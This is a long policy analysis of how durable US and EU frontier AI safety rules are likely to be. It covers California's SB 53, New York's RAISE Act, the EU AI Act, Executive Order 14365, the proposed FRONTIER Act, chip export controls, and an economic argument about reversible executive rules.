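Plaintiffs have a better chance when they ask a court to make an agency finish a specific task. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to discrete steps that the law requires, which includes writing a required regulation but excludes general complaints that an agency is doing its job badly. Congress had set no deadline for the small-business lending rule, and the bureau agreed to a timetable only in 2020, after community groups had sued. With a deadline, the groups would not have had to argue that the delay was unreasonable. Even with a deadline, a judge who orders an agency to issue a rule normally cannot dictate its content.

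Congress can get around reluctant officials by letting private parties sue companies directly. It has to do so clearly, because since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) courts have been unwilling to assume that a statute gives private parties a right to sue. Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for this, because the company had sent only their reports to third parties.

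This makes a duty to publish information easier for outsiders to enforce than a duty to report it confidentially. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters could sue over the government's failure to make a lobbying group disclose its finances because the law entitled the public to that information. If a statute required developers to publish their safety plans and allowed private suits, a researcher who could not obtain a plan might make a similar argument. Since *TransUnion*, the researcher would probably also have to show some harm from not having the plan.

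State attorneys general are more reliable enforcers because they have their own staff, budgets and voters. Congress let them enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, although a state cannot sue a company while the federal government's own case against that company is pending. If the TikTok law had also let states enforce it, a state could have sued Apple or Google in February 2025 regardless of what Bondi had promised them. Developers would have good reason to oppose such a clause in a federal AI law, and the law's supporters might have to drop it to get 60 votes in the Senate.

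## Frontier AI statutes in force and before Congress

Congress has not passed a law that sets safety duties for frontier AI developers, but California, New York and the European Union have. State and EU officials enforce these laws, so a US president cannot suspend them by telling the Justice Department not to enforce them, as Trump did with the TikTok law. All three laws are new. Their first duties on frontier models began in August 2025, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027.

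### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, covers much more, from hiring software to medical devices. Only its chapter on "general-purpose AI models" is comparable with the two state laws.

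| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Similar framework and reports; report serious incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Document each model and summarise its training data; for systemic-risk models, also test them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure them |
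| Left to officials | Reporting procedures, and whether a federal rule can stand in for the state's incident reports | Registration, fees and further rules | The computing threshold, the designation of individual models, and guidance on compliance |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
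| Penalties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for departing from them. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore lower its own standards without approval, although the statute still requires it to have a framework.

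In California, only the legislature can change the computing threshold, though the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from 2027. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, raise or lower that figure. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a change within three months or revoke the Commission's power to make changes.

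The European Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under an American sunset clause, by contrast, a provision expires unless the legislature renews it.

The Commission also influences how demanding the duties are in practice. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A later Commission could approve a looser code without amending the Act, although the companies' legal duties would stay the same.

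### Changes since the laws passed

Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to amend it, which is common practice in New York. They passed the amendments in early 2026. The original version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments removed this prohibition, so New York, like California, mainly regulates what companies publish and report. They also reduced the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and postponed the law's start to 2027.

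The amendments strengthened the law in one respect, by creating an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services and letting it write rules. A regulator with its own staff may find problems the attorney general would miss, but a future governor can appoint people to the office who don't look for them.

The EU has changed more of its law. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, including the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission let those duties begin on schedule the following month. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, and on 7 May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the part about AI. It moved these dates:

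| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
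| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to fine their developers. It gave the Commission more responsibility for supervising AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. News reports that the EU "delayed the AI Act" are therefore misleading about frontier AI, although frontier developers benefit from the extra time for marking content.

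California's SB 53 has had no known amendment, delay or adverse court ruling, but its enforcement is harder to judge. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards required by its own framework. OpenAI denied the accusation. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, so the group could not take its accusation to court, and the law can go unenforced if an attorney general loses interest.

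### How Congress can displace a state law

Federal law is supreme over state law under the Constitution, so Congress can stop California from enforcing SB 53 without the state's consent. Congress also has more room to bargain than when it repeals one of its own laws, because a preemption bill can replace state duties with federal ones, which may win votes from members who want regulation. The two main federal bills on frontier AI both take this approach.

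Proposals to preempt state AI laws while offering little in return have done much worse. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of its budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and gave up in December.

A preempted law usually stays on the state's books. In *In re Rahrer* (1891), the Supreme Court held that once Congress allowed Kansas to apply its alcohol ban to some imports, the state could enforce the existing ban without passing it again. So if Congress preempted SB 53 for a few years and the federal law then expired, California could probably enforce SB 53 again immediately.

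### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, soon after the attempt to use the defence bill had failed. Trump gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department had to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list state laws it considered onerous, including any that compelled developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
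- Commerce had to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

None of this repeals a state law. The Constitution gives supremacy to federal laws and treaties, so a presidential order that rests on neither normally cannot displace a state law. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on the rights of Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor the treaties had made the ruling binding on state courts.

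A federal agency can override state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck down the Federal Communications Commission's general ban on state net neutrality laws because the commission had given up its own authority to impose such rules on broadband. The commission's power over AI models is even more doubtful, since Congress created the agency to regulate communications by wire and radio.

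The Justice Department's lawsuits also face difficulties. One argument is that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's rules on how farmers keep pigs, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states.

The free speech argument is more promising for opponents of SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 also makes companies publish their policies. California can answer that a developer's account of its own safety tests is closer to a factual product warning than to an opinion on a political controversy. In a similar dispute, a federal judge made an early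 ruling for the state in March 2026, refusing xAI's request to block a California law on disclosing training data.

The funding threat could work without a court victory, because a state may decide that keeping its law isn't worth losing the money. Congress created the $42 billion broadband programme in 2021, and the order targeted the roughly $20 billion left after states had paid for new networks. States could argue that Congress never authorised a condition about AI.

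Colorado shows how federal pressure can matter even if nobody wins in court. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's law on discrimination by AI systems, which Trump had criticised by name in the order. The next month, before the law had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one. State politicians had wanted to rewrite the law for two years and had already postponed it once, so the lawsuit was at most part of the reason.

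A later president could revoke Order 14365 and disband the task force in a day, but a court ruling that SB 53 violates the First Amendment would remain in effect.

### The Great American AI Act: three years for everything

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a draft for comment rather than a formal bill. The draft would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, much as California does, and to hire a licensed outside organisation to check whether they were complying and whether their safeguards were adequate.

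The draft would also write the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law, with defined duties and up to $100 million a year for three years. A commerce secretary could then no longer abolish it, or change its mission alone as Lutnick did in 2025. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, although CAISI could also charge fees.

However, almost all of this would expire three years after enactment, including CAISI's statute, the transparency duties, the outside audits and the preemption of state laws. The whistleblower protection has no end date.

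If Congress had passed the draft on 1 January 2027, companies would have had until 1 January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and those duties would have ended on 1 January 2030. The duties would have lasted two years, roughly the last year of one presidential term and the first year of the next, so a successor who disliked them would only have had to wait for them to expire.

The preemption clause has no similar delay, so states would immediately lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, up to a year before the federal frameworks were due. The gap would be partial, because developers would have to publish reports on new models from the start. They would probably also leave their California frameworks online, but the state could no longer penalise them for ignoring those frameworks.

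Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties instead. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. A group of House Democrats working on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

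The common end date would at least have prevented preemption from outlasting the federal duties. If Congress had let both expire, states could have enforced their own laws again. Developers who wanted a single national standard would therefore have had a reason to support renewal, but they could also have used the deadline to seek preemption with weaker duties.

### The FRONTIER Act: no end date

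On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, a separate bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the June draft. It has no sunset clause. It divides developers of models above 10^26 operations by size:

| Developer | Size, over the previous three years | Main duties |
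|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also have a licensed organisation assess its safeguards at least every six months |

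Much of this is in the bill's text, including the topics a framework must cover and fines of up to $1 million a day. A new administration could not remove those duties by regulation. It could still weaken them through several decisions that the bill leaves to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote.

In the June draft, officials could only recommend that Congress change the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. An administration hostile to the law might raise them until few companies qualified, though a court could object, because the bill tells officials to cover developers whose activities pose catastrophic risks. The bill does not authorise lowering the thresholds, and developers are learning to train capable models with less computing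 power. Only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

It is also unclear whether a later administration could undo an increase in the threshold. It could repeal the regulation and argue that the original threshold had returned. Companies would reply that the repeal was a decrease, which Congress had not authorised. To avoid the dispute, Congress could let officials lower a raised threshold, but not below the statutory figure.

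The outside assessments of very large developers depend even more on officials. The duty would begin one year after the under secretary first licenses an organisation able to do the work. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a court could enforce that deadline. But if officials wrote rules that no applicant could meet, the assessments would never begin. The yearly compliance audits are less exposed to this risk, because they would start one year after enactment and the auditors would not need a licence.

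The bill would let state attorneys general sue developers, which would partly protect the law from a president who stopped enforcing it. But attorneys general would first have to opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write. A hostile administration could try to keep states out by never writing those regulations. States would have a good argument that Congress did not intend this, and the sponsors could settle the matter by amending the bill to let attorneys general opt in by letter.

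Federal non-enforcement would do more damage under this bill than under most laws because of its preemption clause. States could not adopt or enforce laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. A developer could use that clause as a defence in court even if federal officials had stopped enforcing the law. States kept out of the opt-in system could not enforce the federal duties or replace them. The June draft would have limited this situation to three years, but the FRONTIER Act would let it continue until Congress acted.

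The word "new" leaves the clause's scope somewhat unclear. California could argue that SB 53's duties already exist and are therefore not new. Developers would answer that "new" means additional to the federal duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors say they want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which supports the developers' reading. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive because it is not among the three subjects.

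### Limits on emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary a power that no current statute clearly provides, to suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors attached conditions that Anthropic did not have when it received its letter in June 2026:

| Stage | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Before a provisional order | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
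| Provisional order | Lapses after 45 days at most; the developer can request a hearing, and officials must decide within 30 days |
| Final order | Requires written findings, lapses after 90 days, and needs new findings for each renewal |
| Court review | A federal court can strike down a final order as arbitrary |

These orders would be short-lived by design, but the power to issue them would be permanent. Under the Export Control Reform Act, by contrast, a restriction can last indefinitely while the legal authority for it remains in doubt.

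The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the government restricted its model for that reason in any other way. Officials could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, for example, relied on the risk that the company's models would reach foreign military intelligence, which need not involve an imminent catastrophe. The clause covers restrictions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a judge might consider reasons beyond the official one. Commerce would still keep much of its power to control exports.

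### Where the bills stand

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action in early September. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. If the FRONTIER Act lapses, Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

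Within seven weeks, between June and July, the sponsors dropped the sunset clauses, narrowed the preemption to three subjects, and moved the heaviest duties from companies with more than $500 million in revenue to those with more than $5 billion over three years. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that he had supported the first draft "so we could develop a better bill". The July version is probably more durable if it passes, but preemption without an end date may make it harder to pass.

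### Writing chip controls into the defence bill

Congress is closer to a decision on AI chips. Officials can loosen the current controls on sales to China without Congress, as they did for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026. Supporters of stricter controls want to limit that discretion.

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the annual defence bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to add three bills on chip exports, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

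- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, after giving allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls.

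Neither house had voted on the final text by 4 December. Nvidia, with the White House's support, had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill.

The ban would stop the current president from approving a sale, which no regulation can do. But if Trump signed the bill in December 2026 and the ban lasted exactly 18 months, it would end in June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office. It would therefore bind only the administration that Congress is worried about now.

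The 30-day review gives Congress little power to block a licence. Because of *INS v. Chadha*, Congress would have to pass a law to do so, and the president could veto it. Congress has had a similar review of major arms sales for decades and has never stopped one by passing a resolution of disapproval. The delay can still give opponents time to negotiate changes.

The tracking requirement may last longest in practice. Commerce would write the detailed rules and could make them lenient, but manufacturers that had built tracking into their chips would have little reason to remove it. Nvidia announced the same week that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

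### How often lawmakers have weakened the enacted laws

The known cuts to these laws came before the affected duties took effect. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act before its new start date. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Colorado replaced its law, before companies had to comply with either. SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models have remained intact since they took effect.

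This fits the earlier finding that distant start dates make a law's provisions easier to remove. But the surviving duties also apply to far fewer companies than the EU's high-risk rules do, and require less than the original RAISE Act did, so their content may explain their survival as much as their timing does. None of these duties has been in force for 18 months yet. The table counts changes to each law up to 5 December 2026 and excludes the companies' unsuccessful requests and the federal bills.

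| Law | Times weakened | By whom | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None known | Nobody | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Once | New York's legislature and governor | Removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, cut the maximum fines and postponed the start |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | None known | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU AI Act: other duties | Once | European Parliament and Council, on the Commission's proposal | Postponed the high-risk rules, content marking for existing systems, and national sandboxes |

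## Does reversibility count for or against using existing authority?

Officials can usually undo an executive measure on frontier AI faster than legislators can repeal a law. Some people see this as a reason to leave AI safety to Congress, since companies may not prepare seriously for a rule they expect to disappear. Others see it as an advantage while the risks are still so uncertain. The answer depends largely on how companies behave when they doubt that a rule will last.

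### A firm that doubts the rule

Suppose the government requires AI developers to test new models for dangerous abilities. A company can hire contractors for each test or spend $10 million to set up its own testing team. The team saves the company $4 million for each year the rule lasts. The rule is certain to last the first year. At the start of each later year, officials reverse it with the same probability, p.

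The rule will last 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p years on average. If the company values future savings as highly as immediate ones, its expected benefit is 4/p.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Average life of the rule | Expected benefit | Benefit minus set-up cost | Chance of recovering the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 40 | 30 | 81% |
| 20% | 5 years | 20 | 10 | 64% |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 10 | 0 | 36% |
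| 50% | 2 years | 8 | −2 | 25% |

At 40%, the company only breaks even on average, and that average depends on a few cases in which the rule survives for many years. The company needs three years of savings to recover its costs, and the rule has only a 36% chance of lasting that long.

The numbers are invented. The model includes savings to the company but not the public benefit of better tests, so a team that loses the company money could still be worth having. It also gives the team no value after the rule ends, although customers or California might still want the test results. Discounting, which the model leaves out, would lower the team's value by making savings in distant years worth less.

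The model also spreads the risk evenly over time, but in practice it is highest when a new president takes office. Suppose that will happen in a year, and each inauguration from then on brings a 50% chance of reversal. A rule that survives an inauguration then lasts eight more years on average, which is worth 32 to the company. If the company builds its team now, its expected net gain is 10: the 4 it saves in the first year, plus half of 32, minus the set-up cost of 10. If it waits a year and builds the team only if the rule survives, its expected net gain is 11, which is half of the 22 left after subtracting the set-up cost from 32.

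So building the team now would be profitable, but waiting is slightly better. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". To keep this choice open, the government has to accept a year of makeshift testing.

Power companies have behaved much this way. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited pollution that drifts across state lines, and opponents challenged it in court. In *Waiting on the Courts*, a 2017 draft paper, Dorsey found that coal plants with a lower chance of having to comply bought less of the expensive pollution-control equipment and cut their pollution by less. Many switched to that equipment after the court decided to enforce the rule. The draft estimates that the uncertainty added $386 million to the cost of complying. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), points out that changes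 of political power create the same kind of uncertainty as lawsuits.

The economist Dani Rodrik reached a similar conclusion about economic reforms in indebted developing countries. Investors had good reason to wait until they knew whether a reform would last, so even moderate doubt could act as "a hefty tax on investment". A sensible reform could therefore do harm if investors did not believe it would last.

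Doubt about future policy does not always delay investment, however. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* points out that tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then change in large jumps, and that earlier research on uncertain prices does not show that this kind of uncertainty holds back investment. A firm that expects to lose a tax credit may invest sooner to claim it. Executive rules on AI also tend to change in jumps. A developer that expects the next government to be stricter might build its testing team early, even if the current rule is weak.

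### The argument for waiting for Congress

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, comes close to making the whole argument against using existing authority, though no single author makes all of it. The institute responded to the June 2026 letter to Anthropic by calling for frameworks durable and predictable enough for other countries to build on American AI. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, likewise saw a need for "a more stable equilibrium". Combined with the economics, these views form an argument with four premises.

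1. Safety duties work only if companies expect them to last.

Some rules can work even if companies don't expect them to last. Executive Order 14110, for example, required companies to share test results, and a company can hand over results it already has on the day the government asks. An emergency restriction also has to work at once, however long people expect it to last. Expected duration matters much more for duties that make a company build something. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service, for instance, may mean redesigning data centres over several years, and a company that expects the duty to end in two years may do the minimum.

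2. Executive duties tend to end when the presidency changes hands.

Order 14110 and the AI Diffusion Rule fit the premise that executive rules don't last, but the 2022 chip controls do not, and export controls lasted seventeen years on emergency powers. Thrower's research on executive orders suggests that the greater danger is a succeeding president with very different views.

Freeman and Spence argue in *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014) that agency policies can last a long time if they survive in court, because companies adapt to them. One of their examples is the electricity grid. From 1996, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to hand control of their power lines to independent regional operators. The 1935 law it was working under did not let it require this, so it offered incentives, such as making merger approval depend on taking part. Regional operators came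 to run the grid in much of the country, with very little help from Congress.

Freeman and Spence's other main example was the Environmental Protection Agency's use of the Clean Air Act to limit greenhouse gases from existing power plants, which they called the agency's boldest step. The Supreme Court suspended the resulting rule in 2016, before companies had to comply, and the agency repealed it under Trump in 2019. Unlike the grid operators, which had been running for years, the rule never had time to become part of the industry.

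*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) explains why that time matters. It distinguishes formal entrenchment, in which a legal rule makes a policy hard to change, from functional entrenchment, in which the policy changes the politics around it. Social Security, the federal pension programme, has no special legal protection. It lasts because it gave older Americans something to defend and helped turn them into a powerful interest group. Levinson and Sachs also borrow the example of a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It cannot stop its successors from repealing a ban, but it can replace the concrete paths with gravel.

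An executive rule on AI could become entrenched in the same way. If the government required outside audits, audit firms would hire staff and lobby to keep the requirement, and developers that had passed their audits might not want new rivals to avoid them. But this support takes years to build, so officials would need to finish the rule early in a president's term.

3. A reversal wastes what companies spent on complying.

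How much companies waste on complying with a rule that is later reversed depends on what the rule requires. Reports under Order 14110 would have cost about fifteen large developers very little, and a company that hired testers for those reports could use the same people to comply with California's law. Exporters had more to lose from the AI Diffusion Rule, because Commerce waited until two days before the compliance date to say that it would not enforce the rule.

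Ginsburg and colleagues list duplicated switching costs as one drawback of temporary laws, because people pay once to adapt to a law and again when it ends. A reversal also penalises companies that complied early and rewards those that waited. Companies will remember this when the next rule arrives, so a reversal may do more harm to later rules than to the one that ended.

4. A reversal can leave the government less able to act than before.

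If Congress disapproves a rule, the agency cannot issue another that is substantially the same. But Congress has never disapproved a rule on AI, and other kinds of reversal leave the agency's underlying power intact. The risk of disapproval is therefore a weak reason not to write important rules, though it is a reason to finish them before the cut-off for review by the next Congress.

The argument is therefore strongest for duties that are expensive to prepare for, especially if the two parties disagree about them. It gives officials little reason to stop collecting information from developers while they wait for a statute.

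### The argument for trying a rule now

Durability also has a disadvantage. Levinson and Sachs report a common objection to entrenched laws, that later legislatures know more than earlier ones and should be free to use that knowledge. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) develops this objection into a case for making policy in stages. It concerns statutes with end dates, so the argument needs some adjustment to apply to executive rules.

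1. Knowledge of AI risk changes faster than Congress acts.

Rapid change in AI is a good reason to let officials revise the details of a rule. Since Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in 2023, developers have learned to train capable models with less computing power, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety. But legislators can create a duty by statute and still let officials revise the details, as the EU's AI Act does by allowing the European Commission to adjust its computing threshold.

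2. A mistaken rule is cheap to remove if officials made it under existing powers.

This holds for orders and letters but not for most regulations, which an agency can repeal only after taking public comments and giving reasons that a court will accept. Commerce did not have to follow that procedure when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, yet exporters spent more than a year unsure which controls still applied.

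Gersen adds that people often misjudge newly recognised risks, particularly after a shock, and that a temporary measure gives their alarm time to fade. The controls on Anthropic's models may be an example, since many security experts thought the threat was overstated and officials lifted the controls within three weeks.

Opponents also have less reason to fight a rule they expect to end soon, so it may be easier to adopt. But its supporters have less reason to defend it. Gersen shows that a temporary law is worth less to its beneficiaries than a permanent law with the same content, because the benefits stop sooner.

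3. Officials reverse rules because of what they have learned.

Being able to reverse rules improves them overall only if officials are more likely to reverse mistaken rules than sound ones. Gersen's reasoning depends on this premise, which is the weakest part of the argument when applied to executive rules. Suppose a government issues 100 rules, of which 60 are sound and 40 mistaken. If elections end half of each kind, 30 sound rules and 20 mistaken ones remain, and the share of sound rules is still 60%. If officials instead follow good evidence, they might end 30 of the mistaken rules and only 6 of the sound ones, which would raise the share of sound rules to about 84%.

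Trump revoked Order 14110 within hours of taking office, too soon to have assessed what the Commerce Department had learned from its reports. Congress does not necessarily follow the evidence either when it decides whether to renew a temporary law. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the underlying permanent policy, not on the temporary policy itself.

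*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) describes two better examples from earlier controls on software. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls, after it became clear that officials could not contain published mathematics. After a 2013 international agreement to control "intrusion software", Commerce proposed a rule so broad that it covered the tools of legitimate security testers. It withdrew the proposal after researchers and companies objected. Industry lobbying contributed to both decisions, but the objections were also correct.

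Commerce likewise lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after government staff tested a new safeguard. In all three cases the administration corrected its own policy. This suggests that executive rules can improve within a presidency, and that a new president may then discard the improved version.

An election can still be a legitimate reason to reverse a rule. Gersen distinguishes questions that have a correct answer, given the facts, from questions about what people prefer. Whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon is a question of fact, and a new president does not change the answer. How much risk the public should accept for faster progress is partly a matter of preference, which voters are entitled to settle. Most AI rules involve both, and a president who revokes a rule seldom says whether its factual judgment or its preference was wrong.

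Sunset clauses have an advantage over executive orders because they require legislators to review a rule periodically. In 1787 Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for at most two years at a time, because it would force legislators to reconsider whether to keep one and vote on it in public. An executive order can continue for decades or end in a day without anyone having to review it.

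4. A trial period shows Congress what to put in a statute.

In December 1970 President Nixon created a permit system for water pollution under an 1899 law meant to keep rivers open to ships. The legal scholar Michael Herz (Jotwell, 2015) notes that the system never became fully established. But it was a forerunner of the permits in the Clean Water Act, which replaced it two years later. Ginsburg and colleagues give a more local example, a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, that people could try before settling on a permanent law.

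A trial has to run long enough to produce useful evidence. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the controls on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. Order 14110 lasted fifteen months, but Commerce used that time for a pilot survey and a regulation it never finished. If a president signed the same order on the first day of a term and Commerce took fifteen months to finish the regulation, developers could file eleven quarterly reports before the next inauguration. Those reports might be enough to show whether companies' tests predict the problems that users later find.

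Congress also has to see the results. The Defense Production Act keeps most of what companies report confidential, and the White House has refused to publish its framework for early access to models. Officials may learn a lot from both, but much of that knowledge could leave with them when the administration changes.

So far, legislators seem to have learned more from the text of Order 14110 than from its operation. Its threshold of 10^26 operations reappears in California's and New York's laws and in the FRONTIER Act. The threshold gave lawmakers a familiar starting point, but their reuse of it is not evidence that the number was right.

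Kysar doubts that temporary laws tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. Gersen accepts part of the criticism, warning that legislators may pay less attention to a measure because it is temporary, and that renewing a good law takes time and gives its opponents another chance to end it. The argument for trying out an executive rule is therefore strongest if officials start early, publish what they find, and commit in advance to a date for deciding whether to continue.

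### Easily withdrawn, easily imposed

Another objection to easily reversible rules is that they can be unfair. A Cato Institute commentary argues that the Anthropic letter failed to meet several principles of the rule of law: people should know the rules and be able to adapt to them in advance, and officials should act only with clear authority and treat like cases alike. The same argument can be made more generally against relying on quick executive powers.

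1. The procedures that make a rule slow to remove also make it slow to impose.

Repealing a rule usually requires the same procedure as making it. An agency that must take comments and give reasons when it repeals a rule had to do the same when it made the rule, and export controls are exempt from these requirements in both cases. One exception is the Obama-era immigration programme that officials created by memorandum but could not end without considering the people who relied on it. Congress could create another by allowing quickly issued orders that lapse unless officials justify them.

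2. Without those procedures, officials can single out one company and need not explain why.

Commerce restricted two Anthropic models but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although R Street says the same technique worked on it. Cody cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had completed it more often in its first evaluation.

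Officials could therefore have argued that Anthropic's models were more dangerous, and a danger confined to one company's model can justify an order to that company alone. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security reason. David Sacks, who offered one in public, was no longer the White House's AI adviser. Without an official explanation, outsiders could not tell whether Commerce had found a real difference or was punishing a company already fighting the Pentagon in court.

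3. The power continues to threaten companies after officials withdraw the order.

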